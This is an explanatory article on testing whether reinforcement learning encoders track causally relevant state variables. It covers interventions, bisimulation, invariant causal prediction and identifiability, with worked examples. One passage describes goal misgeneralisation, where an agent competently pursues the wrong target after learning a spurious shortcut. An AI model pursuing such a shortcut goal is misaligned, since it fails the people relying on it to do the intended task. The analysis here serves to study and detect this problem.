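# Testing whether reinforcement learning encoders track causal state variables

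## Encoders, policies and interventions: the basic setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Many agents act from camera images. An image of 84 by 84 pixels in three colour channels contains 21,168 numbers, few of which matter to the task, so the agent usually uses a learned function, the encoder, to turn each image into a much shorter vector before it picks an action. The encoder should keep the quantities that cause what happens in the task, such as an object's position, but it may instead keep something that merely accompanied those quantities in training, such as the object's colour. This error may not show until the environment changes.

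### From observation to action

Researchers usually model the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function P, a reward function R and a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for that step. The current state and action fix these probabilities, however the agent got there, which is the "Markov" part. From time t onwards the agent collects the return:

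Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for a policy with a high expected return. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

An agent with a camera never receives the state itself. An observation function turns the state s into an observation o and can lose information on the way: one still image does not show how fast anything is moving. (In a block MDP, a special case, every observation belongs to exactly one state.) The encoder, written φ, maps the observation to a vector z = φ(o). Each number in z, or each block of numbers, is a code. The policy head then picks an action from z, so the whole path runs:

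state s → observation o → codes z = φ(o) → action a

The policy head cannot use information that the encoder drops unless it has some other input, and it does not necessarily use the information that the encoder keeps.

Researchers commonly train an encoder and policy head in one of two ways. In end-to-end training, the reward signal adjusts both together. This objective does not explicitly include state variables; training moves the encoder's parameters towards whatever raises the return on the training data. In the other approach, researchers train the encoder separately, often on images alone, and then fit a policy head to its output.

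### A robot finger and a coloured cube

In *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents*, Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues (2021) took the second route with a three-jointed robot finger that moves over a bowl-shaped stage holding a cube. Seven variables generate the images: three joint angles, the cube's two position coordinates, its orientation and its colour. In the reaching task, the finger has to reach the cube, which starts at a random position. The success score is 0 if the fingertip ends no closer to the cube than it began, and 1 if it touches the centre of a face.

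All seven are causal variables, meaning that someone can set them from outside and that doing so has effects. Only some are relevant variables, meaning that they influence the reward now or later. Cube position is relevant because it determines where the finger must go. The joint angles are relevant because they determine where the fingertip is and how a given motor command will move it. Orientation matters little, if at all, and can be left aside. Colour is a nuisance variable because repainting the cube changes the pixels but not the reward for any movement.

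Träuble and colleagues also passed the joint angles and velocities directly to the policy head, as plain numbers alongside the codes. This matters for any test of the encoder, because the agent could perform just as well if the encoder ignored the joints, but would have no way to find the cube if the encoder left out the cube's position.

### Seeing and setting

Statements such as "colour has no influence on the reward" need a model of what causes what. The usual one is the structural causal model. In the form that Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, give, each variable gets its value from an assignment:

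Xᵢ := fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here PAᵢ denotes the parents of Xᵢ, the variables that directly cause it, and Uᵢ is random noise, independent of the noise in the other assignments. The sign := marks a direction, because changing a parent changes Xᵢ, but forcing a value on Xᵢ does not affect its parents. The causal graph has an arrow from each parent to each of its children.

An intervention changes one or more of these assignments and leaves the rest alone. A hard intervention replaces fᵢ with a constant, written do(Xᵢ = x). A soft intervention changes the function or the noise, for instance by making a variable more random. *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) defines the probability of an outcome y under do(X = x) as the probability of y in the model after the hard intervention. This can differ greatly from the conditional probability P(y | X = x), which concerns cases where X happened to equal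 x. *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a barometer, whose low reading is evidence of a storm unless somebody produced it by tampering with the instrument.

The same gap appears with the cube once its position and colour go together in training. Let position be 0 for left and 1 for right, and let colour be 0 for blue and 1 for red. Suppose the script that generates the training scenes works like this:

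- B := the result of a fair coin flip, 0 or 1
- position := B
- colour := B with probability 0.9, and 1 − B otherwise

Position and colour then agree 90% of the time. Red cubes on the right make up 45% of scenes and red cubes on the left make up 5%, so the probability of position 1 on seeing colour 1 is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. The intervention do(colour = 1) replaces the third assignment with colour := 1. An intervention can affect only what is downstream of it, and position is not downstream of colour, so the coin still decides the position and the probability of position 1 is 0.5. Pearl's general rule gives the same number. It divides the joint probability of each scene that has the chosen colour by the probability of that colour given its parents, which gives 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5 for the red cube on the right and 0.05 / 0.1 = 0.5 for the red cube on the left.

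The coin B is a confounder, a variable that causes two others and so makes them statistically related even if neither causes the other. (In reinforcement learning the term often concerns actions and rewards. If doctors give aggressive treatment mainly to the sickest patients, the records can make a helpful treatment look harmful.) Other scripts could have produced exactly the same training images with no confounder at all:

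| How the script works | P(position = 1), seeing colour 1 | P(position = 1), setting colour to 1 | P(colour = 1), setting position to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B causes both | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position causes colour | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Colour causes position | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The column for seeing is the same for every script, so no amount of passive data on these two variables can show which script produced it. Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate this with the correlation between storks and human birth rates across Europe. The difference matters here because, under the last script, colour would influence the reward through position and would count as relevant. A simulator removes the uncertainty because the experimenter wrote the script and can change any line of it.

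Interventions also give a precise way to describe a new environment. Schölkopf and colleagues hold that any change in a real-world distribution comes from a change in at least one causal mechanism. On that view, two environments are versions of one causal model that differ by interventions on some variables. *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulator that takes this approach for the same robot platform. Users can set block colours, sizes, masses and positions, among many other variables, one at a time or together. Each variable has two separate ranges of values, so an experimenter can train an agent in one range and then test it with a single variable, such as colour, moved to the other. Because nothing else has changed, any drop in score can be attributed to the change in colour.

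Interventions differ in whether they change the movements the agent should make. New colours change the images but not the right movements. In a pushing task, a heavier block that looks the same can require different movements, so an agent that fails with it may still have an encoder that reads every position correctly.

### How a shortcut passes training

Take two encoders that each output a single code. One outputs the cube's position and the other outputs its colour. Give both the same policy head, which sends the finger to the right when the code is 1 and to the left when it is 0, and let an episode pay 1 if the finger reaches the cube and 0 if not. The average reward then depends on how often colour and position agree:

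| Environment | Agreement | Encoder reads position | Encoder reads colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90% | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| A second, separate coin sets the colour | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Every cube is red | 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Colour usually mismatches | 10% | 1.0 | 0.1 |

An average score of 0.9 looks like success because the best attainable score is rarely known in realistic tasks. An experimenter who knew that 1.0 was attainable might be suspicious. With perfect agreement in training, however, both encoders score 1.0, and no amount of further training data of the same kind will distinguish them.

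Trained agents do take such shortcuts. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added eight inputs to the four physical quantities in CartPole, a standard task in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The added inputs hinted at the best action during training and turned into noise at test time. A standard learning algorithm with all twelve inputs averaged a return of 416 in training conditions and 15 at test time, while the same algorithm with only the four physical quantities scored 500 in both. With a heavier pole, the agent with the hints did better in training, 490 against 346, but fell to 14 at test time while the other scored 347. Choosing between the two by training reward would therefore have favored the wrong agent. The experiment offers no way of finding the right variables, since the researchers removed the misleading inputs by hand.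 It also involved no images, so the shortcut did not have to pass through an encoder that compresses pixels.

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, ran the image-based counterpart on four simulated control tasks. In each task, the agent's body came in two slightly different shapes that called for different policies. During training, one shape was blue 95% of the time and the other was green 95% of the time, and the researchers then swapped these probabilities. On the cart-and-pole task, SVEA, which trains on altered images to make agents more robust, had an average score of 233 straight after the swap. Adding a training objective that discourages overlapping information in the codes raised the average to 746. When the researchers instead made colour independent of shape, the averages were 372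 without the objective and 879 with it.

Some of that gap existed before the colours changed, since plain SVEA also earned less in training, particularly on the rare combinations of body and colour. The figures after the swap therefore mix poor learning with poor transfer, and they measure the whole agent, not just the encoder. Existing disentanglement scores, which rate how far each code depends on only one true variable, assume that the variables are independent, so Dunion and colleagues examined the encoder by mapping which pixels influenced each code.

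Dunion and colleagues point out that agents create misleading correlations by acting, even without a careless script. As a policy improves, the agent's position comes to correlate with the goal's. A finger that has learned to reach the cube ends most episodes there, and in those final images an encoder could estimate the cube's position from the finger alone. The estimate would be wrong whenever the finger was somewhere else, including at the start of every episode.

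High training reward therefore does not validate a representation. Low reward in a new environment is not a clean verdict on it either. Suppose the encoder outputs two codes, one for position and one for colour, both perfectly accurate, and the policy head uses the colour code. This agent earns 0.9 in training and 0.5 once colour is independent, exactly like the agent whose encoder had lost the position altogether. Here the repair is to retrain the policy head, whereas the other agent needs a new encoder. (An agent that competently pursues the wrong target in this way is a case of goal misgeneralisation.) Reward alone cannot separate the two cases, so a test of the representation has to take three questions one at a time:

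1. Which variables should the encoder track, given the task?
2. Does the encoder track them, and does it go on doing so when somebody intervenes on the environment?
3. Does the policy head use them?

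## Which state variables are causally relevant to a task

Grading an encoder requires a list of the variables it should track. For the robot finger, common sense gives most of the list, which includes joint angles and cube position but not cube colour. Common sense is less reliable when variables affect one another over several time steps, and even for the finger it tends to miss something. The formal approach starts by defining when two states are interchangeable, and from this derives a rule that anyone can apply to a causal graph.

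### States that behave alike

A block MDP is an MDP whose states are hidden. An emission function q(x | s) produces the observation x from the state s, and no two states can produce the same observation. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) studies families of these tasks that share states, transitions and rewards and differ only in the emission function, so repainting the cube gives another task in the same family.

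Many observations are then different pictures of the same situation, and bisimulation makes "the same situation" exact. A way of sorting states into groups is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in one group satisfy two conditions for every action a:

- R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a)
- P(G | s₁, a) = P(G | s₂, a) for every group G

The second condition compares the chances of reaching a group, not a particular state, so the definition takes later rewards into account. If the same actions would lead from s₁ and s₂ to different expected rewards ten steps later, the two states cannot share a group. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a dishwashing robot. It has to distinguish kitchens with dirty plates in different places, but it can ignore new wallpaper because that changes neither the rewards nor what follows from any action.

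An encoder is a model-irrelevance abstraction if grouping observations by its output gives a bisimulation. Such an encoder never merges states that differ in ways relevant to the task. It need not merge states that differ only in irrelevant ways, so within one environment an encoder that copies the entire image also qualifies.

### The causes of the reward, and their causes

Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues gives a rule for selecting variables based on the definition. Suppose that the observation is a list of separate variables, that the variables at one time step affect only the reward at that step and the variables at the next, and that each environment results from an intervention on one variable. Let S_R be the variables that appear in the reward function. Let AN(R) be S_R and all its ancestors: the variables that affect S_R one step later, the variables that affect those, and so on.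 Then an encoder that outputs exactly the variables in AN(R) is a model-irrelevance abstraction in every environment of the family.

Two observations with the same values for the variables in AN(R) have the same reward, because the reward depends only on those variables. They also lead to the same distribution over the variables' next values, because every direct cause of a variable in AN(R) is also in AN(R).

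An encoder needs to track more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, cart position and pole angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting the return also requires the two velocities, because an upright pole that is swinging fast is about to fall, unlike one at rest. An encoder that kept only what predicts the immediate reward would therefore lose two of the four physical quantities. *Causality-Inspired Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) likewise recommends finding the causal parents of the reward, then their ancestors in the dynamics.

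For the finger, the rule adds the joint velocities to the list, because they affect the next joint angles. People tend to overlook these velocities. Some causes act only while the script sets up the scene. If colour decided where the cube started, for example, repainting the cube before setup would change the reward. Once the episode is running, though, two scenes with the same position and different colours are bisimilar, so an encoder that reads the position can leave colour out.

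### Finding the causes by comparing environments

The causal graph is usually unknown. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen introduced in 2016, finds the direct causes of a target variable from data gathered in several environments. It relies on the fact that the relation between the target and its direct causes stays the same when other parts of the system change, provided that nothing intervenes on the target itself. For each subset of the candidate variables, the method fits a linear model that predicts the target and tests whether the coefficients and the variance of the errors are the same across environments. It returns the variables that appear in every subset that passes.

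Zhang and colleagues apply this repeatedly in an algorithm called linear MISA, for model-irrelevance state abstraction:

1. Start with an empty set S and with the reward as the only target.
2. Take a target and find its direct causes by invariant causal prediction.
3. Add any new causes to S, and make the next value of each one a target.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no targets remain.

(The printed pseudocode adds causes to S before it checks whether S already contains them, so a literal implementation would stop at the direct causes of the reward.)

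Their test case has three variables, with fresh noise ε at every step:

x₁′ = x₁ + ε₁
x₂′ = x₂ + ε₂
x₃′ = x₂ + ε₃

The paper gives no explicit reward for this example, so we take r = x₁ + x₂. Nothing depends on x₃. However, the new values of x₂ and x₃ both come from the old x₂ and differ only by noise, so an encoder could easily track x₃ instead of x₂.

The three training environments have different noise levels. Predicting r as x₁ + x₃ leaves an error of ε₂ − ε₃, whose spread varies between environments, so the subset {x₁, x₃} fails. The subset {x₁, x₂} passes because it leaves no error in any environment. The subset {x₁, x₂, x₃} also passes, with a weight of zero on x₃. x₁ and x₂ are the only variables in every passing subset, so only they go into S. In the next round, the algorithm finds that x₁′ depends on x₁ and x₂′ on x₂. This adds no new variables to S, so the algorithm stops. If the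 reward had been x₃ alone, the first round would have added x₃ and the second would have added its cause, x₂.

A predictor fitted to all three variables might instead be r̂ = x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.1x₃, whose error is 0.1(x₃ − x₂). In training, x₃ − x₂ is only noise, so the typical error is about 0.14 if each noise term has variance 1. But setting x₃ to 1,000 by hand while x₂ is 0 makes the error 100. For any weight w on x₃, the intervention do(x₃ = c) adds wc to the prediction and nothing to the true reward, so the error is unbounded unless w is exactly zero, which ordinary least squares almost never gives from finite data. In the experiment, the predictor restricted to x₁ and x₂ had no generalisation error under such interventions, while the error of the predictor with all three variables grew with x₃.

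The example also shows that AN(R) need not be the most compact choice. The sum x₁ + x₂ predicts the reward and the distribution of its own next value, so an encoder that outputs only the sum keeps all the information needed for the task. That encoder would still fail a test for x₁ and x₂ as separate variables.

Linear MISA assumes that the relations are linear. It also needs the variables to be supplied in advance, so it cannot work from pixels. It scales poorly because the number of subsets doubles with each added variable, passing a million at twenty variables.

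### Learning the abstraction from images

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) applies the idea to learned encoders. It trains an encoder φ and a linear predictor w to minimise the total prediction error over the training environments, with the constraint that w must be the best possible predictor from φ's output in each environment separately. Suppose cube colour agrees with cube position 90% of the time in one environment and 70% in another. The best prediction from colour then has 90% confidence in the first environment and 70% in the second, so no single w is optimal in both, and the constraint pushes φ to discard colour.

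The constrained problem is generally too hard to solve, so the inventors of IRM replaced the constraint with a penalty. Zhang and colleagues found the result "very brittle to tune". Their own nonlinear version of MISA uses two encoders. One, φ, feeds a transition model and a reward model that all environments share. The other, ψ, feeds a separate transition model for each environment, and a decoder combines the two predictions into the next observation. A classifier meanwhile tries to tell from φ's output which environment an image came from. The training loss is

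J = J_D + α_R J_R − α_C H

where J_D is the error in predicting the next observation, J_R is the error in predicting the reward, H is the classifier's uncertainty, and the α terms are weights. Since φ earns credit for keeping the classifier uncertain, whatever gives the environment away should end up in ψ.

The researchers trained this model on Cheetah Run, a simulated running task, with two randomly chosen background colours, and measured its prediction error on two others. It predicted more accurately than the same method trained on a single environment and than a model with one decoder trained on the pooled data. IRM's error started much higher and fell slowly. In an imitation task that used two camera angles for training and a third for testing, MISA's error in predicting an expert's actions still rose, but more slowly than the error from single-task and multi-task training.

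A third experiment trained agents to earn reward on a task in which a cart must swing a pole up. The researchers gave the agent the physical quantities directly, plus a misleading copy of one of them. This copy equalled the true quantity times 1 in one training environment, times 2 in the other and times 3 at test time. They also added noise to the true quantity, so the copy was the cleaner signal. MISA had a much smaller gap between training and test performance than either IRM or a standard algorithm trained on the pooled data.

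These results are only indirect evidence that nonlinear MISA isolates the ancestors of the reward. The researchers measured reward in an experiment with a linear encoder and no images, and measured prediction error in the experiments with images. They did not compare the learned codes with the true variables in any of these experiments.

A predictor that satisfies an invariance constraint can also still rely on nuisance variables, and better tuning would not fix this. Suppose the cube's brightness follows its position with slope 1 in one training environment and slope 3 in the other, while its size follows position with slopes 3 and 1. Both slopes change between environments, but the sum of brightness and size has slope 4 in each. If the noise is equal in the two environments and the encoder's direct estimate of position is imperfect, adding this sum improves the prediction in both and satisfies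 the IRM constraint. The predictor then fails in a third environment where brightness and size vary independently of position. In linear cases like this one, each environment after the first rules out one more such combination, so the experimenter needs more environments than nuisance variables.

The fault arguably lies with the environments, since an experimenter who has a simulator can remove the coincidence by randomising brightness and size separately. But this works only for nuisance variables that somebody has thought of. MISA's classifier can also lead φ to discard a relevant variable. If cubes lie mostly on the left in one environment and mostly on the right in the other, cube position helps to identify the environment, so the loss pushes φ to discard it.

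### Controllable, predictable, or enough to act on

Many encoders are trained to capture a property close to relevance, often because they can learn it without a reward. Each of these properties differs from relevance for some variables, so a test that uses one in place of relevance will fail good encoders or pass bad ones.

Control is the most popular substitute. Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, describe an agent that walks past a pond. Its own position responds to its actions, while the ducks, the ripples and the sunlight follow their own course. They split the hidden state into an endogenous part s and an exogenous part ξ, whose transitions separate:

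T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ)

*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) defines the control-endogenous state as whatever the agent can control plus whatever affects its control, such as an obstacle in the way of a robot arm. Its algorithm, AC-State, learns to predict the first action taken between one observation and another several steps later, with a limit on how many distinct outputs the encoder may use. Distractors such as ducks don't help predict the action, so the limit pushes the encoder to discard them. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) lists the assumptions behind AC-State's guarantee, including finitely many endogenous states and deterministic transitions between them, so the guarantee doesn't cover a finger with continuous joint angles.

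Whether a driver should stop depends on the traffic light, even though the driver cannot change the light and the light does not affect how the car responds to the wheel. *Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) reduces this case to a single bit. At each step the bit keeps its value with probability 0.5, and the agent earns 1 if its action matches the bit. Training an encoder on control does not push the encoder to keep the bit, because the agent cannot change it. Training on prediction does not either, because the bit's current value carries no information about the next one, which leaves the reward as the only signal that distinguishes the bit from noise.

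Some methods designed for control leave out variables that matter to the task but that the agent cannot control. *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) states that its encoder will not represent a goal that is part of the state, since the agent cannot move the goal. Such an encoder would omit a target painted on the finger's stage. *CF-JEPA* (2026) uses only the controllable part of its representation for control, and notes that this cannot handle things that interfere with the task, such as an object that blocks the view. Denoised MDP, an earlier method, sorts information by whether it is controllable and whether it is relevant to the reward, but treats only information that is both as useful. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), it therefore tends to overlook uncontrollable factors that influence the reward.

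*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) separates controllability from reward relevance. It divides the codes into four groups, gives the action only to the two controllable groups, and predicts the reward from the two reward-relevant groups. One of the reward-relevant groups is uncontrollable, so it can represent something like a traffic light. On tasks without distractions, the method scored 14% higher than the pretrained model it started from, though its normalised score was still only 0.199. The reward-relevant groups did not encode background changes.

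Predictability has the opposite problem as a criterion, because variables that are irrelevant to the task can still be predictable. Ducks swim along fairly smooth paths, so tracking each one helps an encoder trained to predict the future. Efroni and colleagues show that one such method, which learns to distinguish real transitions from fake ones, can use the ducks to do so and ends up with a separate abstract state for every combination of ducks and agent position. Lamb and colleagues make the same point about a divided freeway, where an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, represents every car on the far side of the barrier.

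Bisimulation ignores features that don't affect present or future reward, such as the ducks. But Efroni and colleagues point out that if the reward is the same everywhere the agent has been, all states look bisimilar and a learned encoder may merge them. This problem explains much of the appeal of control and prediction as training signals, but it doesn't show that either one picks out the right variables to test for.

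The remaining neighbour is sufficiency for the best action. Li, Walsh and Littman set out a hierarchy of abstractions in 2006, from those that preserve the most to those that preserve the least, and Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each one guarantees:

| What the abstraction preserves | Does planning with it find a best policy? | Does Q-learning with it find a best policy? |
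|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions (model-irrelevance) | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes | Yes, though the values may not settle |
| The best action only | Not always | Not always |

One example is a grid world with four variables: X, Y, Color and Counter. One action carries a larger penalty the higher Color is, but it is never the best action. Preserving the value of every action under the best policy requires X, Y and Color. Preserving the best action and its value requires X and Y, and preserving the best action alone requires only X. Planning with X alone still gives a worse policy, because it groups squares that share a best move but lie at different distances from the goal, which makes the planner's value estimates inaccurate.

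A variable can also change the reward without changing which action is best. In a route-planning problem from *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the reward for driving along a road is 1 divided by the road's cost, plus the current traffic level Xₜ. Traffic follows Xₜ₊₁ = 0.9Xₜ + noise whichever road the car takes, so it raises or lowers the reward of all routes equally. By Theorem 1, traffic is relevant because the reward depends on it directly, but a driver choosing a route can ignore it. The paper proposes removing such variables because their fluctuations hide the differences between routes.

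Which list to test against therefore depends on how people will use the encoder. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) notes that training an encoder end to end with a policy is one way to get an abstraction that preserves only the best action. Such an encoder may drop traffic, or even Y in the grid world, and still work perfectly with its own policy head. If somebody freezes it and trains a new policy head on its output, as Träuble and colleagues did with their separately trained encoders, the missing Y becomes a defect. AN(R) is the safer list for an encoder that has to work with more than one policy head, with a note beside each variable that affects only the size of the reward.

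### Where the premises fail

Theorem 1 assumes that each observation determines the state. A single image of CartPole violates this assumption because it shows neither of the two velocities that are causally relevant under the theorem. An image in which a finger hides the cube also violates it. When two states produce the same image, no encoder can give the right output for both, and Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the resulting error in estimated values. A fair test therefore either gives the encoder several frames or excludes the invisible variables from its score.

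The theorem also requires that the interventions not alter the reward or anything in AN(R). If they change how an ancestor behaves, such as by making the cube heavier in a pushing task, the environments no longer have the same dynamics. The list of variables may still be right, but equal values on the list no longer imply equal futures across environments. Starting the cube in a new place does not cause this problem, because bisimulation depends on what follows from a state, not on how often the state occurs.

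This requirement conflicts with those of invariant causal prediction. If the three-variable environments differed only in the noise on x₃, the reward would have the same distribution in all of them, so the empty subset would pass the invariance test and the algorithm would return no causes. Finding x₁ and x₂ requires intervening on them, and Zhang and colleagues vary the noise on all three variables. They note in their appendix that the search still finds the correct variables in such environments, although the model-irrelevance guarantee no longer holds across them. An experimenter can resolve the conflict by intervening on every variable in one set of environments to find the list, and only on variables outside the list in a second set to test the encoder.

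Zhang and colleagues prove that if a variable never changes in training, an abstraction that includes it passes every check on the training environments but can fail once the variable changes. For example, if every training cube is red, we cannot tell from the data whether colour matters.

### When the dynamics or the variables change

*Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that all environments share one list of state variables. It distinguishes tasks in which known variables behave differently from tasks that contain new ones. In the video game CoinRun, a new background colour changes how a known variable behaves. Harder levels also add enemies that attack the player, and a model trained on easy levels has no variable for them.

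CSR learns a model with a set of hidden variables and a causal graph over them. In a new task, it first adjusts a small set of numbers that describe how the observations, rewards or transitions have shifted. If the model then predicts the next observations well enough, CSR keeps its variables. Otherwise, it adds new ones, trains them from scratch and fine-tunes the existing ones. Finally, it prunes variables that are unnecessary according to the graph.

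Yang and colleagues tested CSR on CartPole with image inputs, where the maximum score is 500. After gravity and the cart's mass changed, CSR scored 500, compared with 468 for AdaRL, an earlier method that also separates shared from task-specific factors, and 398 for Dreamer, a widely used agent that plans with a learned model. When they then added friction that varied over time, CSR scored 500, AdaRL 410 and Dreamer 312. CSR also had the highest average in all five Atari games they tested, although searching for the right number of new variables there took hours.

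The friction task shows the risk of judging a variable's relevance by its type. The track's coloured segments indicate its friction, so an encoder that had learned to treat colour as decoration would lose a variable that affects the cart's motion.

High scores do not show that CSR's variables are the relevant ones. CSR's pruning rule is looser than Theorem 1 because it keeps any variable that affects the observation, the reward or another state variable. It can therefore keep a moving background, which affects the observation.

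In *DSAP*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues deal with hidden causes that change between training and test, such as the shape of an object a robot must lift. They learn a causal graph of the dynamics and feed it to both the encoder and the policy head. They prove that if the graph is correct, the codes contain all the state information about the ancestors of the reward, and the same codes can be used for any new reward whose ancestors are among those ancestors. The proof assumes that the state variables are already separate and visible, so it does not cover learning them from pixels.

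For a test that spans several tasks, Walsh and colleagues' cautious rule is to count a variable as relevant if it is relevant to any of them. If a finger has to reach the cube in some environments and push it in others, the cube's mass would then count as relevant, although no encoder can determine it from a still image.

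## What it means for a representation to recover a causal variable

Besides a list of the variables an encoder should track, we need a definition of what counts as tracking them. An encoder trained on images never receives the cube's position in centimetres, so we can't expect it to output centimetres. It might represent the position in other units, on a nonlinear scale, or across several codes. A definition of recovery has to state which of these differences are allowed.

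### Recovery up to a class of transformations

Write s for the vector of true variables and g for the function that renders them as an image. The codes are then z = φ(g(s)), so a single function h leads from the true variables to the codes. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, define recovery through this function: an encoder recovers the variables up to a class of transformations if h belongs to that class. They describe three standard classes, shown here for a cube at x = 3 and y = 1, in centimetres from the centre of the stage:

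| Class | What h may do | Example codes | Codes at x = 3, y = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation and rescaling | Reorder the variables and multiply each by a non-zero constant | −y, 2x | −1, 6 |
| Elementwise nonlinear | Reorder the variables and pass each through its own smooth, invertible function | e^y, x³ | 2.7, 27 |
| Affine | Multiply the vector by an invertible matrix and add a constant vector | x + y + 5, x − y | 9, 2 |

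Permutation and rescaling is the strictest class, and both of the others contain it. In the elementwise example, one code determines x, but a straight-line fit from that code to x leaves errors. In the affine example, no single code determines x, but the linear formula x = (z₁ + z₂ − 5)/2 recovers it from two codes.

Recovery is a property of one trained encoder. Identifiability is the claim that, for a given learner and data, every model that fits the data perfectly recovers the variables up to the stated class. An encoder can recover x and y by luck, even when a scrambled encoder would have fitted the same data equally well. An identifiability theorem does not show that a particular training run reached a perfect fit, so the trained encoder still needs to be tested.

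Encoders often have more codes than there are variables, so Joshi and colleagues extend the definition to let a subset of the codes recover a subset of the variables, ignoring the rest. This still excludes an encoder that represents a joint angle by its sine and cosine, since neither code alone determines the angle. *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition that covers this case by comparing whole groups. A group of codes block-identifies a group of variables if an invertible function links the two groups. The codes x + y + 5 and x − y therefore recover the cube's position as a block, though neither recovers a coordinate. Block-identification may be all we should require for the finger, because only the experimenter's choice of axes distinguishes x and y from a rotated pair.

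### Four properties that come apart

People who call a representation good may mean it has any of four properties. Informativeness is how accurately a probe can predict the true variables from the codes. Disentanglement means each code depends on only one true variable. Invariance to a nuisance variable means the codes stay the same when that variable changes. Causal validity means the codes can replace the true variables in a particular causal question without changing the answer.

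Let the question be how many centimetres a given push moves the cube in x, and let c be the cube's colour, written as a number. Each of these encoders has exactly one of the four properties:

| Codes | Keeps x, y and c | One variable per code | Ignores colour | Valid for the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rotation that mixes x, y and c | Yes | No | No | No |
| c | No | Yes | No | No |
| x + y | No | No | Yes | No |
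| x, and y + c | No | No | No | Yes, using the code x |

One such rotation is:

z₁ = (2x − y + 2c)/3
z₂ = (2x + 2y − c)/3
z₃ = (−x + 2y + 2c)/3

The encoder loses no information about the cube's position x, since x = (2z₁ + 2z₂ − z₃)/3, but repainting the cube changes all three codes. Suppose every training cube has c = 0. Then z₁ + z₂/2 equals x exactly, and a policy head could learn to use that sum as the position. For a cube of any other colour the sum equals x + c/2, so the finger reaches for the wrong place even though the correct position can still be computed from the codes. A highly informative encoder can therefore still leave a policy seriously vulnerable to new colours.

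### Why independent, unlabelled images cannot settle the matter

Suppose x and y are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Their joint density depends only on x² + y², so rotating the axes leaves it unchanged. The rotated coordinates u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2 are therefore also independent and standard normal.

Two simulators can produce the same images with the same frequencies from different variables. One draws x and y and renders the cube at that point. The other draws u and v, converts them to x and y, and renders the cube in the same way. An encoder that outputs x and y is disentangled with respect to the first simulator but completely mixed with respect to the second. A learner that receives only images cannot distinguish the two simulators.

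Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any two or more independent variables with a density, infinitely many invertible functions mix every variable into every other and leave the joint distribution unchanged. This holds even for distributions without rotational symmetry. For example, if x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, we can convert each to the standard normal value at the same percentile, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and convert back. The point (0.9, 0.5) becomes roughly (0.82, 0.82), and the new coordinates are still independent and uniform. More data of the same kind does not help distinguish the original coordinates from the new ones, because both pairs have the same joint distribution.

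The theorem concerns arbitrary data sets, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution. Locatello and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven data sets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without the true labels. A simulator supplies those labels, so an experimenter can check how well a model is disentangled even though the learner has no access to them.

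The two simulators differ under intervention. Changing the line of code that samples x moves the cube along one axis, while changing the line that samples u moves it diagonally.

### What time and actions add

Consecutive images already rule out some of the alternatives. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analyse a method that trains an encoder to give similar codes to related observations, such as neighbouring video frames, while keeping the codes normally distributed. In their model, each variable is independent and standard normal and drifts according to

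z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) · noise

where z is here the true variable and ρ lies between 0 and 1. A code that is linear in the variables has a correlation of ρ from one frame to the next. A purely quadratic code has ρ² and a purely cubic one ρ³, so with ρ = 0.9 the figures are 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73. Since training favours high correlation, any curvature lowers the score, and the best encoders are exactly the rotations and reflections of the true variables.

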